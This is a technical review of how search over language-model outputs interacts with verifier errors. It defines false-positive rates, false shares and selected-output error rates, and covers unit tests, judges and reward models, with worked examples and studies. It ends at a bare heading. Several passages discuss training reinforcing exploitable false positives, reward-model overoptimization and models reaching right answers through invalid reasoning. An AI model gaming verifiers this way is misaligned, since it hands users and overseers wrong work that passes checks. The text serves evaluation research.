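# Measuring verifier false positives on outputs selected by search

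## Verifiers, search and the error rates that are easily confused

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer to a task. In work on large language models, it is usually a computer program or a second model, and it is most often used in search. One model, the generator, produces many candidates for the same mathematics problem or programming task, and the system submits one that the verifier favours. This can raise accuracy substantially without retraining. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in twenty will almost certainly produce a correct answer within a hundred attempts, but the verifier must be able to identify it. Verifiers also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce rewarded outputs more often.

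Verifiers reject some correct candidates (false negatives) and accept some wrong ones (false positives). Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that search recovers fairly easily from false negatives, because the generator can keep producing candidates until the verifier accepts a correct one. False positives are harder to deal with, because once the verifier has accepted a wrong candidate, nothing in the procedure distinguishes it from a correct one, however much computing power is left.

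### Four kinds of verifier

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a candidate, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. If the reference is 1/2 and the candidate ends in 0.5, a checker that compares text rejects the candidate, while one that compares values accepts it. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a measurement in which a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Because answer checkers need a known answer, they are useful for benchmarks and training but cannot help choose among candidates for a problem that nobody has solved.

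Unit tests run a candidate program on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. One task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a program that did this but also truncated every number to an integer, so that 2.5 became 2. The program passed the benchmark's tests, which contained only integers, but failed a larger suite that included fractional numbers.

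A language-model judge is a model instructed to read a candidate and give a verdict. Judges don't need a reference answer or a program to run, but they tend to be lenient. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published verdicts by eight judges on MATH-500 answers. A judge picked at random from the eight accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones.

A reward model is trained to output a numerical score. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Suppose a solution makes sign errors in its third and sixth lines that cancel out. An outcome reward model may score the solution highly because the final answer is correct, but a process reward model could mark down the third line. To turn any score into a verdict, someone sets a threshold and accepts candidates that score above it.

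### How a search chooses its output

Under threshold selection, the system submits any candidate that the verifier accepts. The simplest version generates candidates one at a time and stops at the first that passes the tests. If none passes, the system may submit nothing.

Top-score selection, which most papers call best-of-N, generates N candidates and submits the one with the highest score. N is the search width. The system always submits something, even when every candidate is bad. A common variant adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total, so ten solutions with middling scores that end in 42 can beat one high-scoring solution that ends in 17.

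Some searches apply the verifier before any solution is complete. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested one such method, diverse verifier tree search, which divides the search into independent branches. In each branch, the generator proposes several next steps and sketches a few further steps beyond each. A process reward model scores the results, and the search keeps only the step with the highest score. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The verifier's errors therefore affect which solutions are generated as well as which one the system submits.

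Reinforcement learning carries selection into the generator itself. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm, the model produces a group of candidates for each problem, and each candidate i receives a reward r of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes an advantage,

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant),

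and adjusts the model so that candidates with positive advantage become more likely. With two acceptances in a group of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted candidate gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Whether the acceptances were deserved does not enter the formula. Gupta and Joshi note that the algorithm for this reason amplifies false positives along with everything else that the verifier accepts. They call a false positive exploitable when the model can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

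### Four rates from one table

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct candidates and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Rejected | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, which is 40 out of 800, or 5%. The true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, which is 180 out of 200, or 90%.

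Someone who holds an accepted candidate has a different question: how likely is it to be wrong? The answer is the false share of accepted outputs, 40 out of 220, or 18%. Statisticians know this quantity as the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus precision. The verifier in the table gives the right verdict on 940 candidates out of 1,000, and nearly one in five of the candidates it accepts is still wrong, because the wrong candidates outnumber the correct ones by four to one and a small fraction of a large group is a sizeable number. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

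false share = f(1 − p) / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The p in this formula depends on the generator and the task, so the false share never depends on the verifier alone. The false share can also be smaller than the false-positive rate. Iyengar's judges on MATH-500 had a false-positive rate of 51%, but the false share of what they accepted, averaged over the problems, was only about 28%, because the generator got many of the problems right.

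The selected-output error rate is the probability that the output the system submits is wrong, given that it submits one. This is the rate that matters to the person who receives the output. If the system picks one of the 220 accepted candidates at random, the selected-output error rate is 18%, the same as the false share. If it submits the candidate with the highest score, the rate depends on whether that one candidate is wrong, and the table doesn't show whether the 40 wrong acceptances scored near the top of the range or only just above the threshold. Real searches also run over many tasks of unequal difficulty and at different widths, which can make the selected-output error rate differ from the false share even under threshold selection.

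Published papers use these names inconsistently, so it is safest to check the denominator of any reported rate. Gupta and Joshi and Iyengar use "false positive rate" in the sense given above. Stroebl and colleagues, in their mathematical model, call the true-positive rate completeness and define soundness as one minus the false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the false share of accepted outputs, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of responses that the automatic checker marks correct. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had already used the phrase this way.

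Confusing these error rates can reverse a finding. Iyengar measured the share of wrong HumanEval programs that pass the benchmark's own tests, for 17 generators, and found that it rises with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, whose samples he reused. But their central result concerns the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. Both results can be true. If the weak model gets 100 of 1,000 programs right, the strong one gets 900 right, and every correct program passes, then at Iyengar's rates about 14 of the weak model's 900 wrong programs pass, as do 31 of the strong model's 100. Wrong programs then make up 12% of the weak model's passing programs and 3% of the strong model's. A passing program from the strong model is therefore more likely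 to be correct, even though its wrong programs pass far more often.

### Wrong answers and invalid reasoning

To measure any of the four rates, someone must first decide which candidates are wrong. For programs, studies usually count a candidate as wrong if it fails a larger test suite. Two standards are used for mathematics. The first considers only the final answer, while the second also requires valid reasoning and so counts a right answer reached by invalid reasoning as wrong.

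Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, illustrate the difference with a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The final answer is correct, so an answer checker with the reference 1/4 accepts it. That verdict is a false positive if "wrong" includes invalid reasoning, but not if it means only a wrong final answer. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. Accepting 12,001 when the reference is 12,000 is a false positive on either standard.

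The choice changes the error rates even when the verifier stays the same. Suppose that 20 of the 180 correct acceptances in the table reached their answers by invalid steps, and that all the other correct candidates used valid ones. The stricter standard counts those 20 as wrong, which raises the number of wrong candidates from 800 to 820 and the number of those accepted from 40 to 60. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to 7%, and the false share of accepted outputs from 18% to 27%.

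Human annotators working with Mang and colleagues sorted the flawed solutions of a small model, trained with rewards only for final answers, into six types. In the largest, with 34 cases, the model performed an operation without checking its preconditions, such as dividing by x without showing that x is not zero. Another 22 cases were numerical coincidences like the cancelled sixes. In 21 cases the model generalised from a few examples to a rule that happened to be true, and in 18 it made a convenient assumption that turned out to fit the problem, for instance that a triangle was equilateral. Another 21 were what the paper calls miracle steps, where the correct expression appears without derivation after a confused passage. In one of these, the model had to find all pairs of functions satisfying an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, wrote down the correct pair without explanation,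 and checked it only for n = 1.

The remaining 15 cases contained errors that did not affect the result, such as finding x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x. Even the stricter standard varies between studies in how it treats such errors. Wang and colleagues also counted solutions with invalid reasoning as wrong, including those with omitted steps, logical errors, calculation errors or misread concepts, but they let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer. They might therefore have accepted a solution that Mang and colleagues would count as a false positive. The two papers' rates are not strictly comparable, although both concern right answers with bad reasoning.

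Larger models make such errors too. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 questions on which all of their small model's correct answers had rested on flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. They report flawed solutions in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The denominators are apparently the number of questions each model answered correctly. These figures don't estimate error rates on ordinary problems, because the questions were chosen for their tendency to produce flawed solutions.

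*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) graded answers and solutions separately on 50 problems and found mismatches in both directions. GPT-4o got both right on 14 problems, reached the right answer through a wrong solution on 3, and gave a sound solution but a wrong answer on 2, typically because of a small calculation error. Some of the questions had the form "Is it possible to…?", where "no" has a fair chance of being right regardless of the argument for it.

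The right standard depends on the use. Someone who needs only a number may not care how the model found it, but the method matters to anyone who wants a proof or trains a new model on the accepted solutions. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn the answers without the problem-solving behind them.

### From typical samples to selected outputs

Researchers usually measure a verifier's error rates on typical samples, meaning candidates drawn at random from the generator before any selection. A search submits an output it has selected, so error rates measured on typical samples may not apply to that output.

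An early measurement suggests that a false positive rate measured on ordinary outputs can be a poor guide to the rate on outputs selected by search. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* examined a 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500. Manual inspection found that 8% of right answers, on average, had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The model also scored 84.5% on pass@256, which counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts reaches the right answer. For some of the problems counted as solved, the most frequent answer was wrong and only one attempt was right. An estimated 30% of those single right attempts had flawed reasoning, so applying the 8% figure to them would underestimate the errors almost fourfold. Selecting problems this way also picks ones that are hard for the model, so the difference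 mixes the effect of difficulty with the effect of searching widely.

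## How selection changes the share of wrong answers

Studying a single task holds difficulty fixed, which isolates the effect of searching more widely. Under threshold selection, a wider search alone does not change the share of selected outputs that are wrong.

### One task and one threshold

Suppose a generator produces N candidates for one task, independently of each other. Each is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct candidates at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Iyengar writes a for the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s for the probability that it is accepted at all:

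a = tp

s = tp + f(1 − p)

The system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. Submitting the first acceptance comes to the same thing, because the order of independent candidates carries no information about which are correct. If the verifier rejects all N candidates, which happens with probability (1 − s)^N, the system submits nothing. Otherwise it has at least one acceptance, and any accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many rejections came before it. The probability of a correct submission is therefore

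S(N) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Only the second factor depends on N, and it grows as N increases. In the earlier table of 1,000 candidates, a was 0.18 and s was 0.22. With one candidate, the system submits a correct output 18% of the time, a wrong one 4% of the time and nothing the remaining 78%. With ten candidates, these figures become 75%, 17% and 8%, and with a hundred they are about 82%, 18% and almost zero. Wrong submissions per task more than quadruple between one candidate and a hundred, but the share of submitted outputs that are wrong stays at 18%.

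Iyengar calls a/s the precision ceiling, because the success rate approaches it and never exceeds it. The ceiling is easier to reason about as odds. Among accepted candidates, the ratio of wrong to correct ones is

(f/t) × (1 − p)/p.

More sampling cannot lower this ratio, and more checking lowers it only by reducing f relative to t. A majority vote among judges does not always do this. When Iyengar replaced the single random judge on MATH-500 with a vote of nine such calls, acceptance of correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, but acceptance of wrong ones rose by 2.7 points from a much lower base. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting reinforces errors that most judges share. The ceiling, averaged over tasks, stayed at about 72%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the same nine-call vote raised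 the ceiling from 57% to 64%.

All of this assumes that the candidates are independent. Iyengar notes that his formula does not model duplicate or near-duplicate answers, which may bias its predictions, especially at large widths.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the role of precision on 144 pairings of a model that solves problems with a model that judges the solutions. The solver kept producing solutions until the judge accepted one, up to ten attempts. For each pairing they also computed the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy, which needs only one round of verdicts. This difference predicted how much the search improved on the solver alone, and did so better at ten attempts than at three. It is a good way to compare pairings, but it can misstate the search's error rate. A search submits one output per problem, while precision over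 a whole benchmark pools all the accepted candidates, most of which come from problems the solver usually gets right.

### Late acceptances come from hard tasks

If a verifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, about 2% of the candidates it accepts are wrong on a task where half of all candidates are correct. On a task where only 1% are correct, a verifier with the same rates accepts a set of candidates of which 69% are wrong.

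| Search width | Tasks with a submission | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Selected-output error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 23% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 53% | 10% | 16% |
| 100 | 97% | 64% | 34% | 35% |

Ten candidates are enough for nearly all the easy tasks, so almost every submission that a wider search adds is for a hard task. The risk that a submission is wrong stays constant on each task, but the overall share of wrong submissions rises because more of them are for hard tasks. The system also solves more tasks as the search widens, so a report that gives only the number solved would show steady progress.

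Stroebl and colleagues found that on HumanEval, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. This surprised them at first because each attempt is independent of the last. The share rose because most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given language model. They built a model with two types of task, using values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

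Each rejection is then evidence that the task is hard. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the task is easy falls from 58% before the first attempt to 17% after one rejection and 3% after two. Among accepted programs, 16% are wrong on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt already does more harm than good on average, since it has a 21% chance of producing a false positive and a 15% chance of producing a correct program.

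They also computed this trade-off directly from 200 samples per HumanEval task. When they set the harm of a false positive at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they treated computing as free. The share of false positives rose sharply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

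*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) degraded a perfect verifier by flipping a fraction of its verdicts, using 32 candidates for each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The perfect verifier selected a correct answer for 77.2% of the questions, the share with at least one correct candidate. With 10% of verdicts flipped, accuracy fell to 53.1%. With 30% flipped it was 28.7%, well below the 45.5% from a majority vote without a verifier, and with 50% flipped it was 21.1%, about the same as picking a candidate at random.

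The 10% case shows the effect of the task mix. Flipping a tenth of the verdicts gives a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Since 20.9% of all candidates were correct, about 70% of the accepted ones should have been correct, but the search did 17 points worse. On 23% of the questions every candidate was wrong, and with 32 candidates per question, the verifier would nearly always accept at least one. Those questions contribute few of the accepted candidates, but each can still produce a wrong submission.

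*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for a single late acceptance. The false share on a task is f(1 − p)/s, and if the verifier first accepts the Nth candidate, 1/N is a rough estimate of s. The false share is then about N × f(1 − p). With a false-positive rate of 2%, a solution to a very hard problem that the verifier first accepts on the thirtieth attempt has roughly a 60% chance of being wrong. The estimate is crude because it rests on one acceptance, and at this false-positive rate it can exceed 100% beyond fifty attempts. However, it is right that the false share rises with the number of attempts, and human experts who rechecked accepted answers for the same study found the same pattern.

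These calculations hold t and f fixed across tasks, but real verifiers' rates can vary with difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models as judges on 12 benchmarks. The judges accepted a smaller share of correct solutions on harder problems, while their rate of rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend. If t falls on hard tasks and f doesn't, the false share there is even higher than the fixed rates imply. Iyengar used pooled rates to predict the benefit of extra judge calls on GPQA and overestimated it about twofold, because the judges' rates varied with the difficulty of the question.

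### The top of the score range

Threshold selection treats all accepted candidates alike, so a wrong candidate with a very high score is no more dangerous than one that barely passes. Under top-score selection it is much more dangerous. For a correct candidate with score y to win, the other N − 1 must all score lower. The probability of this is H(y)^(N − 1), where H(y) is the share of all candidates that score below y. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, and each is correct with probability p, so Iyengar obtains

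P(N) = N × p × the average of H(y)^(N − 1) over the scores y of correct candidates.

This version assumes that no two candidates tie. As N grows, H(y)^(N − 1) shrinks towards zero for all but the highest scores. Eventually the result depends only on the fraction of candidates at the very top of the score range that are correct. The precision of all accepted candidates, which set the ceiling under threshold selection, no longer affects it.

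Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is wrong but outscores all correct candidates, perhaps because it contains a phrase that the reward model scores too highly. A search that picks the top-scoring of N candidates then selects a wrong one whenever at least one of these appears. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 0.1% at N = 1, 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. Under threshold selection, if the verifier accepted a fifth of all candidates, including these, one accepted candidate in 200 would have this defect, whatever the value of N.

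The damage may come after a long stretch of improvement. Suppose that 20% of candidates score high, but below the defect, and 95% of them are correct. Another 79.9% score low, and only 10% of them are correct. A single random candidate is then correct 27% of the time. Top-score selection raises this to 85% at N = 10 and 92% at N = 30, but accuracy falls to 86% at N = 100 and 35% at N = 1,000. The results up to N = 30 show no sign of the decline, so extrapolating from small searches would miss it.

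Iyengar tested real scores on 22 attempts by a software agent at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. A language model scored the patches. Submitting the highest-scoring patch resolved more issues than using the best of three fixed thresholds, by 1.8 percentage points at N = 1 and 4.4 at N = 16. Part of this advantage comes from always submitting a patch. With a single attempt, a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches with no others to submit instead. A search of width 16 would meet a one-in-a-thousand defect less than 2% of the time, so the result is not evidence that such defects are absent.

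### Selection at every step

A step-by-step search selects by top score many times, and it may be unable to undo a bad choice. Suppose that at each step the search has a 95% chance of keeping at least one partial solution that can still lead to the right answer. If the steps are independent, 60% of searches still have one after ten steps, and 36% after twenty.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a simple search of this type. At each step, the generator produces K partial solutions, and the search keeps the b with the highest scores and extends each in K/b ways, ending with b finished solutions. Yu and colleagues compared this with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes b complete solutions without a verifier. For both methods, they measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.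 The generators were two models with 7 billion parameters. The verifiers were process reward models and outcome value models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer.

When each method produced only one finished solution, search with a process reward model covered over 20 percentage points more GSM8K problems than repeated sampling. With 16 solutions, search was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search with 32 solutions trailed by about 20 points when it used value models and by nearly 30 when it used process reward models. The gap was wider on harder problems: for one generator with a value model, it was 3 points on the easiest of MATH's five levels and 24 on the hardest. The gap on the hardest level grew to 33 points when the training data for both models excluded that level.

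To find out where searches went wrong, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. Among failed searches guided by value models, 77% to 89% had discarded every valid partial solution at some step. In the rest, the generator had at some point failed to produce one. In a test of the first step with up to 256 candidates, increasing the number of candidates made valid ones available for more problems, but the verifier's success at keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or declined. The verifier failed most often where valid partial solutions were scarce. Choosing partly at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to survive, improved these selections by up to about 12 percentage points, which suggests that the search had relied too heavily on the ranking.

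Coverage is a different quantity from the selected-output error rate. When every finished solution is wrong, the submitted output is wrong too, so these selection failures set a minimum error rate. But with repeated sampling, a verifier must still pick a correct solution out of 32, and Yu and colleagues did not measure that choice. A guided search could cover fewer problems than repeated sampling and still submit the right answer more often.

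### Changing the generator

Error rates measured on one generator's candidates may not hold for another's. Iyengar found that the false-positive rate on HumanEval rose with the generator's ability, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 generators. On MBPP, a similar set of simple programming tasks, the correlation was 0.95 across ten generators. Zhou and colleagues report the same tendency for language-model judges, which rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong solutions from stronger generators. A plausible reason is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail outright, while a strong model's fail only on unusual inputs.

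Stroebl and colleagues report the opposite trend for the share of passing programs that are wrong. The two findings are easy to confuse because the paper's abstract mentions only a "strong correlation" between accuracy and false positive rate, without giving its direction.

From Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o, f rises about twentyfold. By the odds formula, if t stays the same, the false share still falls as long as the ratio of wrong to correct candidates shrinks by a larger factor. In the earlier example, 12% of the weak model's passing programs were wrong. A generator with GPT-4o's false-positive rate of 31% has the same false share if it gets 70% of its programs right, and a lower one if it gets more right. If it moved to harder tasks and got only 40% right with the same false-positive rate, 32% of its passing programs would be wrong. The advantage that Stroebl and colleagues found for strong models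 therefore depends on benchmarks that those models mostly solve.

On such benchmarks, if a strong model's single attempts are correct 85% of the time and a weak model's passing programs are correct 80% of the time, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks they analysed, and 128 of 321 from MBPP, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

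For verifiers that give scores, the threshold may be part of the problem. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong MATH-500 answers from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When he set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what would be expected by chance. The reward models had apparently given higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, both right and wrong. Adjusting the threshold isn't possible for unit tests, which don't have one. It also doesn't help when selecting the top-scoring candidate from a single generator, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which candidate ranks first.

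When the generator and verifier are both language models, the relation between them also matters. Lu and colleagues found that models that solve more problems accept a larger share of the wrong solutions written by themselves or by models of the same family. For solutions from other families, the share falls slightly with ability. A false-positive rate measured on outputs from another family may therefore be too low for a model that will judge its own. Training against a verifier makes this problem more severe because each update changes the generator.

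### When more candidates make selection easier

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, provide the main evidence in the other direction. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write up to 200 responses to each question and then check each response 50 times, usually after rewriting it as a formal argument with lemmas and proofs. Each check gave a yes or a no, and the system submitted the response with the highest share of yes results.

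A larger pool of responses is more likely to contain a correct one. To separate the verifier's performance from this effect, Zhao and colleagues measured how often the system picked a correct response on what they call ambiguous questions, those with at least one response that reaches the right final answer. Accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew, even though the verifier had more wrong responses to reject. The rise is more impressive because larger pools also add questions to the ambiguous set, and correct responses to those added questions are rare.

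Their explanation is that correct responses differ in quality. Some justify every step, while others skip a step or contain a slip that doesn't matter, and the verifier recognises the careful ones more easily. A larger pool is more likely to include at least one careful correct response, and top-score selection needs only one. For example, on a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 124 of 200 responses gave the wrong answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. That response scored 0.98, while the highest-scoring wrong answer scored 0.76. The arithmetic is the same as for the rare defect, except that here the rare candidate with the top score was correct.

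In a separate test on hard MATH questions, with its scores converted into verdicts, this verifier accepted 17% of the wrong solutions and rejected 14% of the correct ones. (The paper uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" the other way round.) These rates are for typical samples, so they give little information about the top of the score range, where this search picks its candidate.

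Zhao and colleagues sought to reduce noise by excluding questions that a majority vote of 200 responses got right, as well as those on which nearly all responses were right or nearly all were wrong, so the rising curves describe only the remaining questions. The curves average 20 random subsamples from one main run and do not show how much a new run would differ. The AIME set also has only 15 questions. On one group of 44 olympiad questions, selection by score got 22.7% right, slightly below the 25.0% for a majority vote, which the researchers attribute to the unusual format of the questions. They judged responses by their final answers, so the results do not show whether the reasoning in the selected responses was valid.

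Even so, the finding is compatible with the rising error rate that Stroebl and colleagues observed. Their system could decline to answer, and widening the search turned refusals into submissions, many of them wrong. The system that Zhao and colleagues tested always answered. At a width of one, it submitted its first response to every question, right or wrong, which left it much more room to improve.

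Under threshold selection, an extra candidate changes the submission only if the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones. The new submissions therefore come from the tasks that have gone longest without an accepted candidate, and the share of wrong answers among them is usually above average. The error rate rises most when tasks differ widely in difficulty and f is large enough for wrong candidates to be accepted on the hard ones. If all the tasks are alike, the error rate does not change.

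Under top-score selection, an extra candidate changes the submission only if it outscores the current leader. The error rate falls if the new candidate is more likely to be correct than the one it replaces, and rises if it is less likely. Which happens depends on both the verifier and the questions. Iyengar tested a score from Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers, on candidates from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring candidate was correct 86% to 93% of the time at widths from 4 to 64, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% with a single judge call per candidate. A team that had tested the score only on mathematics would have had no reason to expect the GPQA result, so Iyengar recommends choosing the selection method with a small labelled trial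 on the tasks in question.

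## Estimating the error rate of selected outputs from a limited number of labels

Expert labels are expensive, so audits are often limited to a few hundred. Labeling a random sample of the generator's candidates would use most of those labels on outputs that a search would never select.

### Why a random audit misses rare defects

Suppose again that one candidate in 1,000 is wrong but outscores every correct one. An audit of 300 random samples has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of containing no such candidate. If n random samples contain none, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 samples. At that rate, 63% of searches over 100 candidates would still select a wrong one.

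To show with 95% confidence that the defect spoils at most 5% of searches of width 100, a team would need to label almost 6,000 random candidates and find no defects. It could instead run 60 such searches and label only the winners. If all 60 are correct, the 3/n rule gives the same 5% limit. Both audits need about 6,000 candidates, but the second needs only a hundredth of the labels.

### How the weight moves to the top scores

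Fitas (2026), in *The geometry of AI validation*, describes top-score selection with two quantities. A candidate's score percentile, u, is the share of candidates for the same task that score below it, from 0 to 1. The function f(u) is the probability that a candidate at that percentile is correct. (This f is a function of the score and has nothing to do with the false-positive rate.) If a search generates n independent candidates, the probability that the winner is correct, which Fitas calls its reliability, is

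R(n) = ∫ n · u^(n − 1) · f(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

This is Iyengar's formula for top-score selection, with percentiles in place of raw scores, so u^(n − 1) is again the chance that every other candidate scores lower. Since the search always submits an output, the selected-output error rate is 1 − R(n).

R(n) is a weighted average of f(u). At n = 1 every percentile has the same weight. As n grows, the weight shifts to the top of the range:

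| Search width | Weight on the top 10% of scores | Weight on the top 1% | Weight on the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A random audit of 300 candidates will include about three from the top 1% by verifier score. At width 100, those three labels account for 63% of the weight in the error-rate estimate. Doubling the size of the audit would yield only about six such labels.

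### Small searches do not determine large ones

Another way to save labels would be to measure reliability at small widths and extrapolate. Fitas examined how large the errors from this can be, using programs that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had collected from two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of the 164 tasks in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. A program's score is the share of 100 model-written unit tests that it passes, and the program counts as correct if it passes the separate HumanEval+ tests.

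Fitas took the measured reliability at widths 1 to 8 as exact and looked for functions f(u) that reproduce all eight values. For the 8B model, these functions gave best-of-100 reliabilities ranging from 0.186 to 0.992, and the observed value was 0.715. For the 70B model, the range was 0.305 to 0.996, and the observed value was 0.788.

These extremes come from contrived functions, and Fitas does not claim they are typical. If the measurements are exact, adding more widths also narrows the range quickly, to 0.690–0.737 for the 8B model with widths 1 to 20. The worst possible ambiguity depends on m²/N, where m is the largest width measured and N is the width to be predicted, so predicting width 10,000 about as well would take exact results up to about width 200. But no team has exact results, and when Fitas allowed for uncertainty about the choice of tasks, the range for the 8B model widened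 to 0.102–0.999, even with 20 widths.

The 1-in-1,000 defect shows why small measurement errors matter. It lowers reliability by at most 0.8 percentage points at width 8, which few audits could detect, but it spoils most searches of width 1,000.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, had already proved a similar limit using the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. They showed that on any one problem, the accuracy of a search depends only on this curve and on p, the share of candidates that are correct. The gains from small searches depend largely on how the verifier performs at lenient thresholds. At large widths, accuracy approaches

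rp / (rp + 1 − p),

where r is the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate at the strictest thresholds. If a fifth of the candidates are correct, a ratio of 4 leads to 50% accuracy and a ratio of 36 to 90%. Two verifiers can have the same rates at lenient thresholds and very different ratios at strict ones.

Dorner and colleagues proved that for any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, other verifiers can match its accuracy as closely as desired up to any chosen width and then fall to 0% or rise to 100%. If higher-scoring candidates are never less likely to be correct, accuracy cannot decline, but it may have nearly peaked or may keep rising to 100%. In one of their experiments, several verifiers performed almost identically on a GSM8K question up to width 3 and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3 judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed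 the same in small searches but differed in larger ones.

The same experiments suggest using individual scores and labels, which contain information that a list of average accuracies lacks. On individual questions, Dorner and colleagues scored and labelled 1,000 responses, estimated the ROC curve, and used it to calculate the accuracy of larger searches. The calculations agreed closely with simulated searches that drew on the same responses.

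Extrapolation has worked in at least one setting. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the average true reward of the selected output followed the curve

d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

with α and β fitted to the data. They chose this form from results up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. The "true" reward in their experiment was the score of a larger reward model, which made labels free. The extrapolation is also shorter than it looks, since a sixtyfold increase in n raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. Their success shows that reward models can behave smoothly over a wide range of n, but a team working with another verifier would still have to check the shape of the curve at large widths. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which extrapolates from small evaluations to large deployments,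 relies on a comparable assumption about the tail of a distribution and proposes testing its fit for each forecast.

### Three ways to spend the labels

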